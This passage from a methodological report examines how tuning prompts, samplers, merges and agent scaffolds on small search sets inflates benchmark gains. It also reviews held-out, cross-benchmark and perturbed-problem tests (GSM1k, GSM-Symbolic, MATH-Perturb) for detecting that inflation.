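Fregonara and colleagues' ranking result depends on every model getting the same amount of tuning. A dispute over min-p sampling shows what happens without that condition. Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method and reported better results than established methods such as top-p, including on GSM8K word problems.

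Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reran the GSM8K comparison with nine model families and sizes, most of them in both a pre-trained and a chat version. They tested plain temperature sampling at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. For min-p, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens), they combined each temperature with six values of the method's own parameter, for 186 configurations per method. They averaged the results for each configuration over three seeds.

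They compared the methods at equal numbers of configurations rather than by each method's overall best score. For each N from 1 to 100, they drew N configurations at random from each method, took the highest score, and averaged it over 150 draws. At equal N, min-p matched the other methods or did worse. Nguyen and colleagues then pointed out that the prompt format suited only Llama models. With the standard format, the results were nearly identical, except that min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.

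Equal N matters because the winner's expected luck grows with the number of configurations tried. In units of the noise, this luck, κ, is 1.54 for 10 configurations and 2.51 for 100. Assuming the 4.1-point individual error used earlier for 30 problems, if one method were tuned over 10 configurations and an equally good one over 100, the second would appear about 4 points better on average. In a separate comparison, where a language model judged pairs of responses, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling.

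Their GSM8K scores are still search scores, because they used the same problems to select the best configuration and to report its score. They suggest that all samplers perform about the same once they are tuned equally, but say this needs more research. Equal tuning makes the comparison fair only if the methods' configurations vary by similar amounts. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) says the project began when a doctoral student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that he could make any method win by choosing which results to present.

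### Prompts and code are not a few settings

The argument assumes that the settings cannot hold much information. A prompt can hold a lot, such as the copied answers in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt, and a scaffold could contain a lookup table of contest answers. There are also 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. With that number in place of the 20 configurations, the worst-case limit for 30 problems is about 440 points, which guarantees nothing because two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points.

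One reply is that a search will rarely choose most of these prompts, since nearly all of them are gibberish. A language model can make this idea precise. The ordinary worst-case limit divides its tolerated failure rate δ equally among k configurations, but the division does not have to be equal. Suppose that, before the search, a language model assigns every possible prompt h a probability P(h), called the prior, and each prompt gets a share δ × P(h) of the failure rate. The shares still add up to no more than δ, and the same calculation as before gives the limit

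τ = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

An equal split over 20 configurations has P = 1/20 and gives the familiar 33-point limit. The limit is smaller for a short, natural prompt than for a long or strange one. It covers every possible prompt at once, so it holds however adaptively the search was done. The only condition is that nobody used the search problems to set the prior. PAC-Bayes bounds, the family this limit belongs to, also cover a random choice among several prompts.

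In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used 150 to 300 examples to compute a related bound for a prompt that asks Gemini 2.0 Flash whether a comment is hate speech. In some searches the optimizer minimised the bound instead of the error, and in some they first gave the prior model a sentence describing the task.

| Optimizer's goal | Task description in the prior | ln(1/P) of chosen prompt | Search error | Test error | Upper limit on true error (90% confidence) |
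|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Bound | No | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
| Bound | Yes | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |

The search for accuracy chose a 30-word question that lists protected characteristics. This prompt had the lowest search error, but its bound on test error is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The search in the last row chose "Is this hate speech?", which has a bound of 47%. Even this is barely informative, because a random guess on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The prompt's actual test error was a quarter of the bound. Test error was also lower when the optimizer minimised the bound with a task description, but Madras and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

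The limits are looser still for a reasoning search. In the simple formula, the four-word prompt's value of 17.4 corresponds to choosing among about 37 million prompts fixed in advance. At δ = 0.05, its limit is 59 points with 30 problems and 19 points with 300, and a 10-point limit requires about 1,050 problems. The 30-word prompt's value was about 2.8 per word, and at that rate a 1,000-word prompt would need about 140,000 problems for the same 10-point limit. Akinwande and colleagues, whose 2023 work Madras and colleagues extend, obtained limits within a few points of the true error, but they had about 10,000 examples.

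So the reply holds only for short, ordinary prompts and large search sets. Long prompts may still generalise, as GEPA's did with 256 search problems, but no current bound guarantees it. The same reasoning applies to scaffold code. A rule to sample three more answers when two disagree is short and contains nothing about any particular problem, whereas each stored answer makes the program longer and less probable under any prior chosen before the search.

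## Transfer from a search set to a different benchmark

Held-out problems from the same contest papers show whether a gain is real for that kind of problem, but they share the papers' answer format, topics and difficulty. A prompt that tells the model to recheck any answer above 999 could help on every AIME paper and do nothing for a physics question whose answer is a formula. A gain can also depend on topic, if the prompt lists number-theory identities, or on difficulty, if the thinking budget suits olympiad problems but wastes tokens on easy ones. A different benchmark changes one or more of these features, so it shows whether the gain depends on them.

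A team compares the gain over the baseline on the held-out problems with the gain on the suite, using the same number of attempts per problem. If the gain on the held-out problems is near zero, selection produced the gain on the search set. A team that runs only the suite and sees no gain can't tell whether the search gain came from selection or was real but didn't transfer to the new benchmark.

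The suite must also be neither too easy nor too hard to show a gain. If the baseline scores 95%, the tuned configuration can gain at most 5 points, and if it scores 3%, the problems may be too hard for any setting to help. On a suite of 200 problems where a tenth of the answers change between correct and incorrect, the measured gain has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a drop in the gain from 5 points to 3 may be noise.

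### Seven layers, run twice

Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, describes a search he ran in 2024 on questions that looked nothing like the benchmarks he reported. He made Qwen2-72B, a language model with 80 layers, run some of its layers twice without changing any weights. Each configuration is a pair (i, j). The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, then goes back to layer i and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. There are 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 such pairs, or 3,241 configurations including the unmodified model.

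Scoring one configuration on the full benchmarks would have taken days, so he used two quick tests. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number. The model had to answer without working, and nearly correct answers earned partial credit. The other used EQ-Bench scenarios (16, according to his later post), in which the model reads about a social situation and predicts, from 0 to 100, how strongly a character feels certain emotions. The pair (45, 52), which repeats seven layers near the middle of the model, had the highest combined gain.

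He applied this pair to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks, where it took first place. The post gives each gain as a percentage of the starting score. Converted to points, the gains are much smaller:

| Benchmark | Score | Published gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
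| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

None of the six benchmarks influenced the choice, so the gains on them contain no selection inflation. That is a strength, because the search score must have included a good deal of luck. If the errors in the 3,241 search scores were independent, the largest would average about 3.6 standard errors, though the actual figure is lower because overlapping blocks behave alike. The benchmarks also differ from the search questions in topic, format and answer length. A gain on five of the six is decent evidence that repeating these layers helps a little on many tasks.

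The leaderboard gain is much weaker evidence that the search found the right layers. Ng tested only the chosen block on the leaderboard, without a randomly chosen block for comparison. If repeating most other middle blocks would also have gained about 1 point, then the general idea of repeating middle layers transferred, and the 32 search questions contributed very little. Ng's arithmetic results suggest this, since repeating almost any block that ended before about layer 60 raised the score. Fewer blocks raised the score on the emotional scenarios. The post also has no error bars or repeated runs, and the seven extra layers gave the modified model about 9% more computation than the baseline.

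His follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, applies the method to a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, and adds a check on larger question sets. The search again used 16 arithmetic questions and 16 scenarios. It covered all single blocks, single layers repeated up to eight times, and 3,024 combinations of blocks. A predictor trained on these results ranked two million more configurations, and he measured the top 100. He then rescored 397 of the best configurations from all these searches on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios.

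Each test is scored from 0 to 1, and the highest combined gain fell from 0.24 in the search to 0.13 on the larger sets. About three quarters of the loss was in arithmetic. In the search, the best single block raised the arithmetic score by 0.120, from about 0.88 to almost perfect. None of the four blocks finally recommended gained more than 0.028 on the 120 arithmetic questions in the larger set. That set has a different mix of operations, so selection may not explain the whole fall.

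Repeating layer 33 alone gained 0.0945 on the 139 scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the search, where every single-layer repeat was tried and none gained more than 0.013 on the 16 scenarios. Either the 16-scenario score badly underestimated this layer's gain, or the unmodified model's score on the 139 scenarios was too low, which would raise every gain measured against it. A low baseline would also explain why the four recommended blocks, which range from one layer to eight, all gained between 0.09 and 0.10 on the 139 scenarios. The follow-up used the same kinds of question throughout, so it tests the selection of blocks but not transfer to other benchmarks.

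### Merged models

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one without further training. Its settings control how much each model contributes and how much of each to discard. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) searched over these settings to combine a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, and tested the result on held-out problems and a separate suite.

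They searched on 1,069 GSM8K problems translated into Japanese and held out another 250 from the same source. They had first searched on GSM8K's training problems, but the mathematics models had already trained on those, so the scores were unreliable. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far, tried 1,000 merges, and they kept the one with the highest search score. The separate suite has nine Japanese-language tasks.

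| Model | 250 held-out mathematics problems | Japanese suite |
|---|---|---|
| Best source model on each test | 30.0% | 66.1 |
| Merge with standard settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Merge with searched settings | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| The same, plus a searched path through the layers | 55.2% | 66.2 |

The merge found by the search scored 16.8 points higher than the merge with standard settings on the held-out problems and 4.2 points higher on the suite. The search had rewarded only mathematics in Japanese, so one would expect a smaller gain elsewhere. A second search then chose a sequence of layers from the merged model and the Japanese model to run the computation through. The resulting model solved eight more held-out problems, a gain of 3.2 points, but lost 4.3 points on the suite.

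The suite includes the same mathematics task under different prompts and marking rules, and the second search lowered the score on that version from 50.0 to 40.0. Even its mathematics gain therefore depended on how the test posed and marked the questions. Akiba and colleagues also tried this step with every combination of source models and reported the best scores, so part of the 3.2 points may come from selection on the test problems.

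Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, cut the computation for such searches about 50-fold by scoring each merge on as little as 2% of the data and estimating the rest with a statistical model of problem difficulty. A search set that small is easy to overfit, so they also ran the search on an Italian model merged with itself. It found no improvement, and they concluded that the gains from their other merges came from knowledge in the mathematics model. This control is weaker than it sounds, because averaging a set of weights with itself returns the same weights, which leaves the search very little to fit.

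Some merges produce no gain that could transfer to another benchmark. In *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026), every method for merging Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version produced a model that scored below the instruction-tuned one on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems.

### Scaffolds on new problems and new models

Recent papers call a scaffold a harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent the code, scores and logs of every scaffold tried so far and let it write new ones. The agent saw results only from the search set.

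In Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the scaffold selected worked examples from a library of more than 500,000 solved problems to show the model. The search used 250 olympiad-level problems and produced 109 candidates. The researchers chose one by its search score with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. They then tested it on 200 unseen problems from other collections, with both GPT-OSS-20B and four models that were not used in the search, allowing three attempts per problem.

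Compared with no library, the scaffold gained an average of 4.7 points across the five models. The paper calls all five held out, although the search used GPT-OSS-20B to select the scaffold. That model gained 3.0 points and the other four gained about 5.1 on average, so the benefit was not specific to the model used in the search. The gains ranged from 1.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 8.7 for GPT-5.4-nano.

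Much of this gain came from having a library. Keyword search of the same library gained 3.4 points over no library, and fetching the five examples closest in meaning gained 4.0. The searched scaffold beat these simple methods by 1.3 and 0.7 points, differences too small to distinguish from zero with 200 problems. For someone who already uses keyword search, there may be almost no gain to transfer. The library could also contain the test problems. Lee and colleagues removed overlaps with a text filter and inspected the top matches by hand, which should catch copies but could miss a reworded problem.

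Their text-classification experiment measures shift loss more cleanly. They searched on three datasets and tested the chosen scaffold on other examples from the same datasets. It scored 48.6%, 7.7 points more than ACE, the strongest hand-designed scaffold. Most of that lead came from a legal dataset, and the new scaffold did slightly worse than ACE on a chemistry dataset. On nine datasets not used in the search, its lead over ACE was 2.9 points. Both leads were measured on examples outside the search, so selection on the search set does not explain the drop from 7.7 to 2.9 points.

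Lee and colleagues searched for a scaffold on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer, and reported results on the same tasks, so their result is a search score. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold they found scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the hand-built one the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks. They argue that splitting so few tasks would have weakened the search, and they checked the code for text copied from specific tasks.

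Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessCompass*, split their tasks by drawing 50 at random for the search from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Their optimizer rejects any edit that names a specific task, test or file, and requires each new rule to state when it applies. It also asks the agent which parts of the scaffold hindered it. It then edits the scaffold's code and written guidance separately and merges the useful changes. They compared it with AHE, an earlier optimizer, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

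| Scaffold | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE, 20 rounds | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, 5 rounds | 66.0% | 60.4% |

HarnessCompass kept 8.8 of the 12.0 points it gained on the search tasks, and AHE kept 3.1 of its 9.0. The intermediate versions of HarnessCompass also show that scores on the 50 search tasks were a poor guide to held-out scores. With only the ban on task-specific edits, it scored 62.0% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the held-out ones. Adding the agent's feedback raised the search score to 66.0% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. Adding the merging step left the search score at 66.0% and raised the held-out score to 60.4%. The last two versions had the same search score but differed by 4.6 points on the held-out tasks, where the standard error of a difference is about 1.5 points if a tenth of the results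 change.

Zhang and Zhou's team also ran the finished scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the search. It gained 3.4 points on the 450 held-out tasks and 8.0 on the 50 search tasks. The larger gain on the search tasks could mean that the scaffold still fits something particular to them, even with a new model, though 50 tasks are too few to be sure. The held-out tasks come from the same Python projects as the search tasks, and nearly half of the full benchmark comes from one project, Django, so the experiment tests transfer to new tasks and a new model but not to a different benchmark.

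### Is the gain in the scaffold at all?

A search over scaffolds attempts each task many times, and repeated attempts solve more tasks even if the scaffold doesn't improve. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with repeated attempts at an equal budget of five attempts per task, using three models and a corrected version of the 89 terminal tasks. One method ran the starting scaffold five times and kept any attempt that passed the task's own tests. The other used AHE to rewrite the scaffold over five rounds.

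The starting scaffold solved 67.6% of tasks with a single attempt and 82.0% with five attempts when the tests were used to pick among them. The rewritten scaffold solved 69.7% with a single attempt. AHE reached 79.0% over five attempts, counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. When the model had to judge its own work without access to the tests, repeated attempts scored 72.3% and AHE scored 67.4%, slightly below the starting scaffold's 68.2% with a single attempt.

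Repeated attempts are better and simpler if the goal is to solve these 89 tasks and the tests are available. For a scaffold meant for future tasks, where no tests will be available to pick the right attempt, the relevant gain is the 2.1 points between 67.6% and 69.7%.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether that gain carries over. They ran the search on 45 tasks, chose the best scaffold on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The three models averaged 63.2% both before and after. They conclude that the method severely overfits its search tasks, but the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. AHE had gained only 2.1 points even on tasks it had searched, so there was little gain to lose. With 34 tasks, the standard error of each model's gain is also about 5 points if a tenth of the results change. A test this small would probably not detect a gain like the 3.1 points AHE achieved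 on 450 SWE-bench tasks.

They did find large gains in long video games, where the agent could rewrite its scaffold while playing. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed scaffold to 77.5 with a rewritable one for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent adapted its scaffold to each game separately, so we can't tell from these gains whether a scaffold from one game would help in another.

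### From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

Reinforcement-learning recipes for reasoning models gave some of the clearest cases of gains on one year's contest that did not carry over to the next. These recipes do more than choose settings, because they update a model's weights by rewarding correct answers. But their builders also chose learning rates, training data and stopping points, and many published results on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran such models under one protocol, with ten seeds on each contest. The gains below are relative to each recipe's starting model.

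| Model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 points | −0.9 points |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| s1.1 (supervised) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.7 | +13.7 |
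| OpenThinker (supervised) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |

The last two models learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions instead of through reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting and that supervised training generalises better. The results give this some support, but Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR used reinforcement learning and kept almost all of their gains, so the training method alone does not explain the losses.

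Difficulty explains most of the fall in raw scores. The starting models also did worse on AIME 2025, with R1-Distill-1.5B dropping from 28.7% to 22.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7% to 8.7%. DeepScaleR fell by 6.7 points, but its starting model fell by 6.4, so the drop is weak evidence of overfitting. Harder problems can also shrink the gain from a recipe that mainly helps with problems the starting model could almost solve. This may have limited LIMR and Oat-Zero, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved fewer than three of the 30 problems in 2025. However, OpenThinker gained 18.7 points on AIME 2025 even though its starting model scored only 7.3%.

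When recipes are selected on AIME 2024, their gains should shrink on average on a new contest, and the recipes that were luckiest on the 2024 problems should lose the most. Running ten seeds doesn't remove the luck of which 30 problems the contest contained. The choice of problems can matter a lot. The supervised model s1.1's gain doubled, from 6.7 to 13.7 points, when the problems changed, so LIMR's fall of almost 11 points is less extraordinary than it looks. Selection on AIME 2024 also can't explain all of LIMR's gains, because LIMR improved on its starting model by 12.2 points on MATH-500 and 10.3 on OlympiadBench, which a recipe that fitted only one contest would not do.

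Training exposure is the hardest explanation to rule out. The 2024 problems had been online for months before these starting models came out, and the 2025 contest took place after their release. Exposure could make the 2024 contest look easier, and it could also inflate a recipe's gain if the recipe made the model better at producing answers it had partly memorized. LIMR's gains on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench do not rule this out, because both benchmarks are older than the model and may have been in its training data.

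The two contests differ in their problems, their difficulty and the chance that the model has seen them before, so comparing them mixes these effects. A random split of the older problems would have isolated the effect of selecting hyperparameters on the search set. Testing the effect of prior exposure requires equally difficult versions of the 2024 problems in a form the model can't have seen.

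## What perturbed versions of a benchmark reveal

A team can rewrite old problems into versions that no model has seen. Suppose a search set contains this problem: "Maya buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15. How many does she have left?" The answer is 57. Possible rewrites differ in how much of the original they keep.

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers | Omar buys 8 boxes of 9 pencils and gives away 20 | The story and the solution steps |
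| Rewording | Of the pencils in the 6 boxes of 12 she bought, Maya keeps all but 15 | The numbers, the steps and the answer |
| An irrelevant sentence | Her brother owns 20 crayons | Everything the solution needs, and the answer |
| A changed condition | She gives away 15 pencils at a time for as long as she can | Most of the wording, though the answer is now a remainder, 12 |
| A newly written problem | A different story that also takes two steps of arithmetic | Only the style, the topic and the rough difficulty |

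New numbers defeat a remembered answer. A changed condition also defeats a remembered method, because subtraction no longer solves the problem.

### Comparing the gain on originals and variants

If a configuration won its search by fitting particular problems, its gain over the baseline should shrink on variants of those problems. To measure this, a team scores both configurations on both sets:

| | 50 original problems | One variant of each | Drop |
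|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned configuration | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Baseline | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Gain | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points |

The baseline was never tuned on these problems, so tuning can't explain its 4-point drop. The variants may be harder, or the model may have seen the originals in training. The tuned configuration dropped 6 points more than the baseline, losing half of its gain.

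Scores on the original problems should come from new runs before they are compared with scores on the perturbed versions, because the search scores partly reflect luck in the sampled answers. Otherwise, a team will attribute to the rewording a drop in score that would also have appeared if they had rerun the original problems.

Even with new runs, this example is inconclusive. Suppose the two configurations get different results on a fifth of the problems. By the paired formula used earlier, √((q − Δ²)/n), the standard error of the gain is 6.1 points on the originals and 6.3 on the variants. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 8.7 points. The gain is 6 points smaller on the variants, and the 95% interval for that change runs from a 23-point decrease to an 11-point increase.

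Writing several variants of each problem helps, but ten variants of one problem are worth less than ten problems. If a prompt helps with one version of the pencil problem, it will probably help with the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the gains on two variants of the same problem. With n problems and m variants of each, the standard error of the gain is

√( (q − Δ²)/(nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ).

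With 50 problems, ten variants of each and ρ = 0.3, this gives an error of 3.8 points. Treating the 500 variants as independent would give 2.0 points. The variants carry as much information as about 135 separate problems, and adding more variants of the same 50 problems could not bring the error below 3.4 points.

The original problems need repeated runs too, or their error will dominate the comparison. With ten runs of each original and the same correlation, the standard error of the difference between the gains is at most about 5.3 points. It can be as low as 2.3, because the originals and variants come from the same 50 problems, so a configuration's strengths on particular problems partly cancel. The check takes 2,000 attempts, more than three times the budget of the example search.

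Testing on variants of the search problems also misses one source of selection inflation. If the search set contains a lot of geometry and the tuned prompt is good at geometry, the variants contain just as much geometry. The gain would then persist on the variants but shrink on other contest papers, so detecting this inflation requires problems that are neither in the search set nor derived from it.

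### Training exposure on school-level problems

Most work on perturbed benchmarks compares models, not configurations, to test whether a model saw the benchmark in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. The set was matched to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

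Three checks suggest that GSM1k problems are comparable to GSM8K problems. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two language models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The models with the largest gap scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that solves 80% of such problems, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance does not explain a drop that large. Phi and Mistral models had a gap at almost every size. The strongest models of the time had almost no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

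Exposure to the test problems explains part of the gap. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the problems a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models assigned them a high one and had almost no gap. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, so a little exposure does not always inflate a score.

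Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen the final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by its benchmark score. Choosing a checkpoint this way is the same kind of selection as in a hyperparameter search, but it is unlikely to account for 8 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is 1.1 points. Even if the checkpoints' errors were independent, the best of 50 equally good checkpoints would score only about 2.5 points above its true accuracy.

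Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and filled them with different names and numbers to make 50 new sets of 100 questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new set. Changing only the names had little effect on average, while changing the numbers had more. They suggested that some models had trained on the test questions, and also argued that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

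Part of their evidence was that scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. For a model that solves 80% of questions, the standard error on 100 questions is 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 independent sets would typically be about 18 points apart by chance. The expected range is smaller here because every set reuses the same 100 templates, but a range of 12 to 15 points is still not clear evidence of fragile reasoning.

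Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models with a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. They computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap, resampling the 100 templates with replacement 2,000 times and keeping each template's variants together. Only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. The other 12 may also have dropped, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points.

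Długosz and colleagues' results on prompts are more relevant to tuning. They gave the eight affected models four other prompts, two of which asked for the solution as a short Python program. For five of the eight, the drop was not significant under any of the four. Whether a model does worse on variants can therefore depend on the configuration, so a drop measured with one prompt may not apply to another. However, nobody had tuned these prompts on a search set, so the experiment does not measure how much of a gain from tuning carries over to the variants.

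### Variants that are harder, or wrong

A score can also fall on variants because the variants are harder. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the GSM-Symbolic questions tend to be larger than those in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. Those models may just be worse at arithmetic with long numbers.

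The same problem can arise in harder mathematics. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, wrote 230 small programs that each produce a question with random numbers and compute its answer. Half of the questions come from MATH and half from the mathematics section of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each program produced five variants. These are some of the results on the MATH half:

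| Model | 115 originals | 575 variants | Problems with all five variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 87.8% | 72.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4% | 46.4% | 25.2% |

Hong and colleagues attribute the drops partly to exposure, since MATH has been public for years. They controlled the difficulty of each program by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. But one of their examples shows how a variant can still be harder than the original. The original problem uses a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is exactly 26. A variant changes the legs to 16 and 10, so the hypotenuse is √356 and the answer is a rounded decimal. The original numbers were chosen to work out neatly, which random replacements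 usually don't.

The LeetCode half also suggests that exposure does not fully explain the drops. Hong and colleagues rewrote those exercises as mathematics questions, a form that models are unlikely to have seen in training. The drops were still about as large as on MATH for DeepSeek-R1 (7.8 points) and o3-mini (5.0 points), and larger for GPT-4o (11.7 points).

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) modifies problems from the hardest level of MATH in two ways. A simple perturbation leaves the original solution method working. A hard perturbation changes only a little of the text, but the problem then requires a different and more difficult method. A model that has learned a shortcut can solve the original and the simple version and still fail on the hard one. The hard version is therefore the better test of whether a tuned prompt pushes the model towards one familiar technique. It is also harder for a model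 with no shortcut, so the team still needs the baseline's score for comparison.

Adding a sentence is the most problematic change, because it is hard to write one that is truly irrelevant. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The expected answer counts all the kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five. On such questions, accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

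*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new distracting sentences, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the 945 were irrelevant. Many of the others, such as a note that a review had reclassified three of a player's baskets, could reasonably change the answer. With the 117 irrelevant sentences, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

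This is good evidence that ambiguous sentences caused much of the original drop, but weaker evidence that current models ignore irrelevant information. A language model chose the 117 sentences, so the selection favours those that language models can recognise as irrelevant. A second model kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but that check has the same weakness. People would have to judge the sentences to settle the question.

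Comparing gains over a baseline is less sensitive to difficult or flawed variants than comparing raw scores, because the baseline faces the same variants. If an ambiguous sentence lowers both configurations' accuracy by 10 points, the gain does not change. But if the variants are too hard for either configuration, the gain shrinks even without overfitting. To check for this, a team can also score a system that it did not tune on these problems, such as a larger model, whose accuracy on the originals is close to the tuned configuration's. If that system's lead over the baseline shrinks as much on the variants, the variants reduce gains in general, and the tuned configuration's smaller gain is not evidence of overfitting.

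### Correcting for difficulty by calculation

In one special case, we can correct for the extra difficulty exactly. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) tested whether years of reuse had led researchers to overfit the ImageNet test set. They had no fresh images from the same source, so they altered the old ones.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. Werpachowski and colleagues shifted each test image that a classifier labelled correctly by up to five pixels in each direction, looking for a shifted copy that the classifier got wrong. If they found one, they replaced the original with it. They left images that the classifier already got wrong unchanged.

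The new set contains far more errors than the old one, so each error x counts only with the weight

1 / (1 + n(x)),

where n(x) is the number of neighbouring images that the procedure would have turned into x.

Suppose a test set contains one of four shifted copies of a picture, each equally likely, and the classifier gets exactly one of the four wrong. Its true error on this picture is 25%. The ordinary test error is 100% if the test set contains the misclassified copy and 0% otherwise, which averages 25% over random test sets. The procedure turns each of the three correctly classified copies into the misclassified one, so n(x) = 3 and the weight is 1/4. The weighted error is therefore 25% whichever copy the test set contains.

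Suppose the developers kept adjusting the classifier until it classified the copy in the test set correctly. The ordinary error on this picture would then be 0%, while the weighted error would still be 25%. When a classifier and a test set are independent, the two error rates are equal on average, so a large gap between them is evidence that the classifier has been fitted to the test set.

The calculation requires that a small shift never changes what the picture shows, and that a shifted picture is as likely to occur as the original. The second condition excludes benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, where the object is always near the centre. *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022) notes that the first version of the 2019 paper reported that one family of classifiers strongly overfit the CIFAR-10 test set, and that the final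 version left out this result.

Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the method on the 1.27 million training images of the VGG16 classifier, where overfitting was certain. The method detected it with more than 99.999% confidence. On the test set they found no evidence of overfitting. The p-value was 0.96, so a gap as large as the observed one would be unremarkable for an independent classifier. A second classifier, which they retrained 120 times, gave a p-value of 1.

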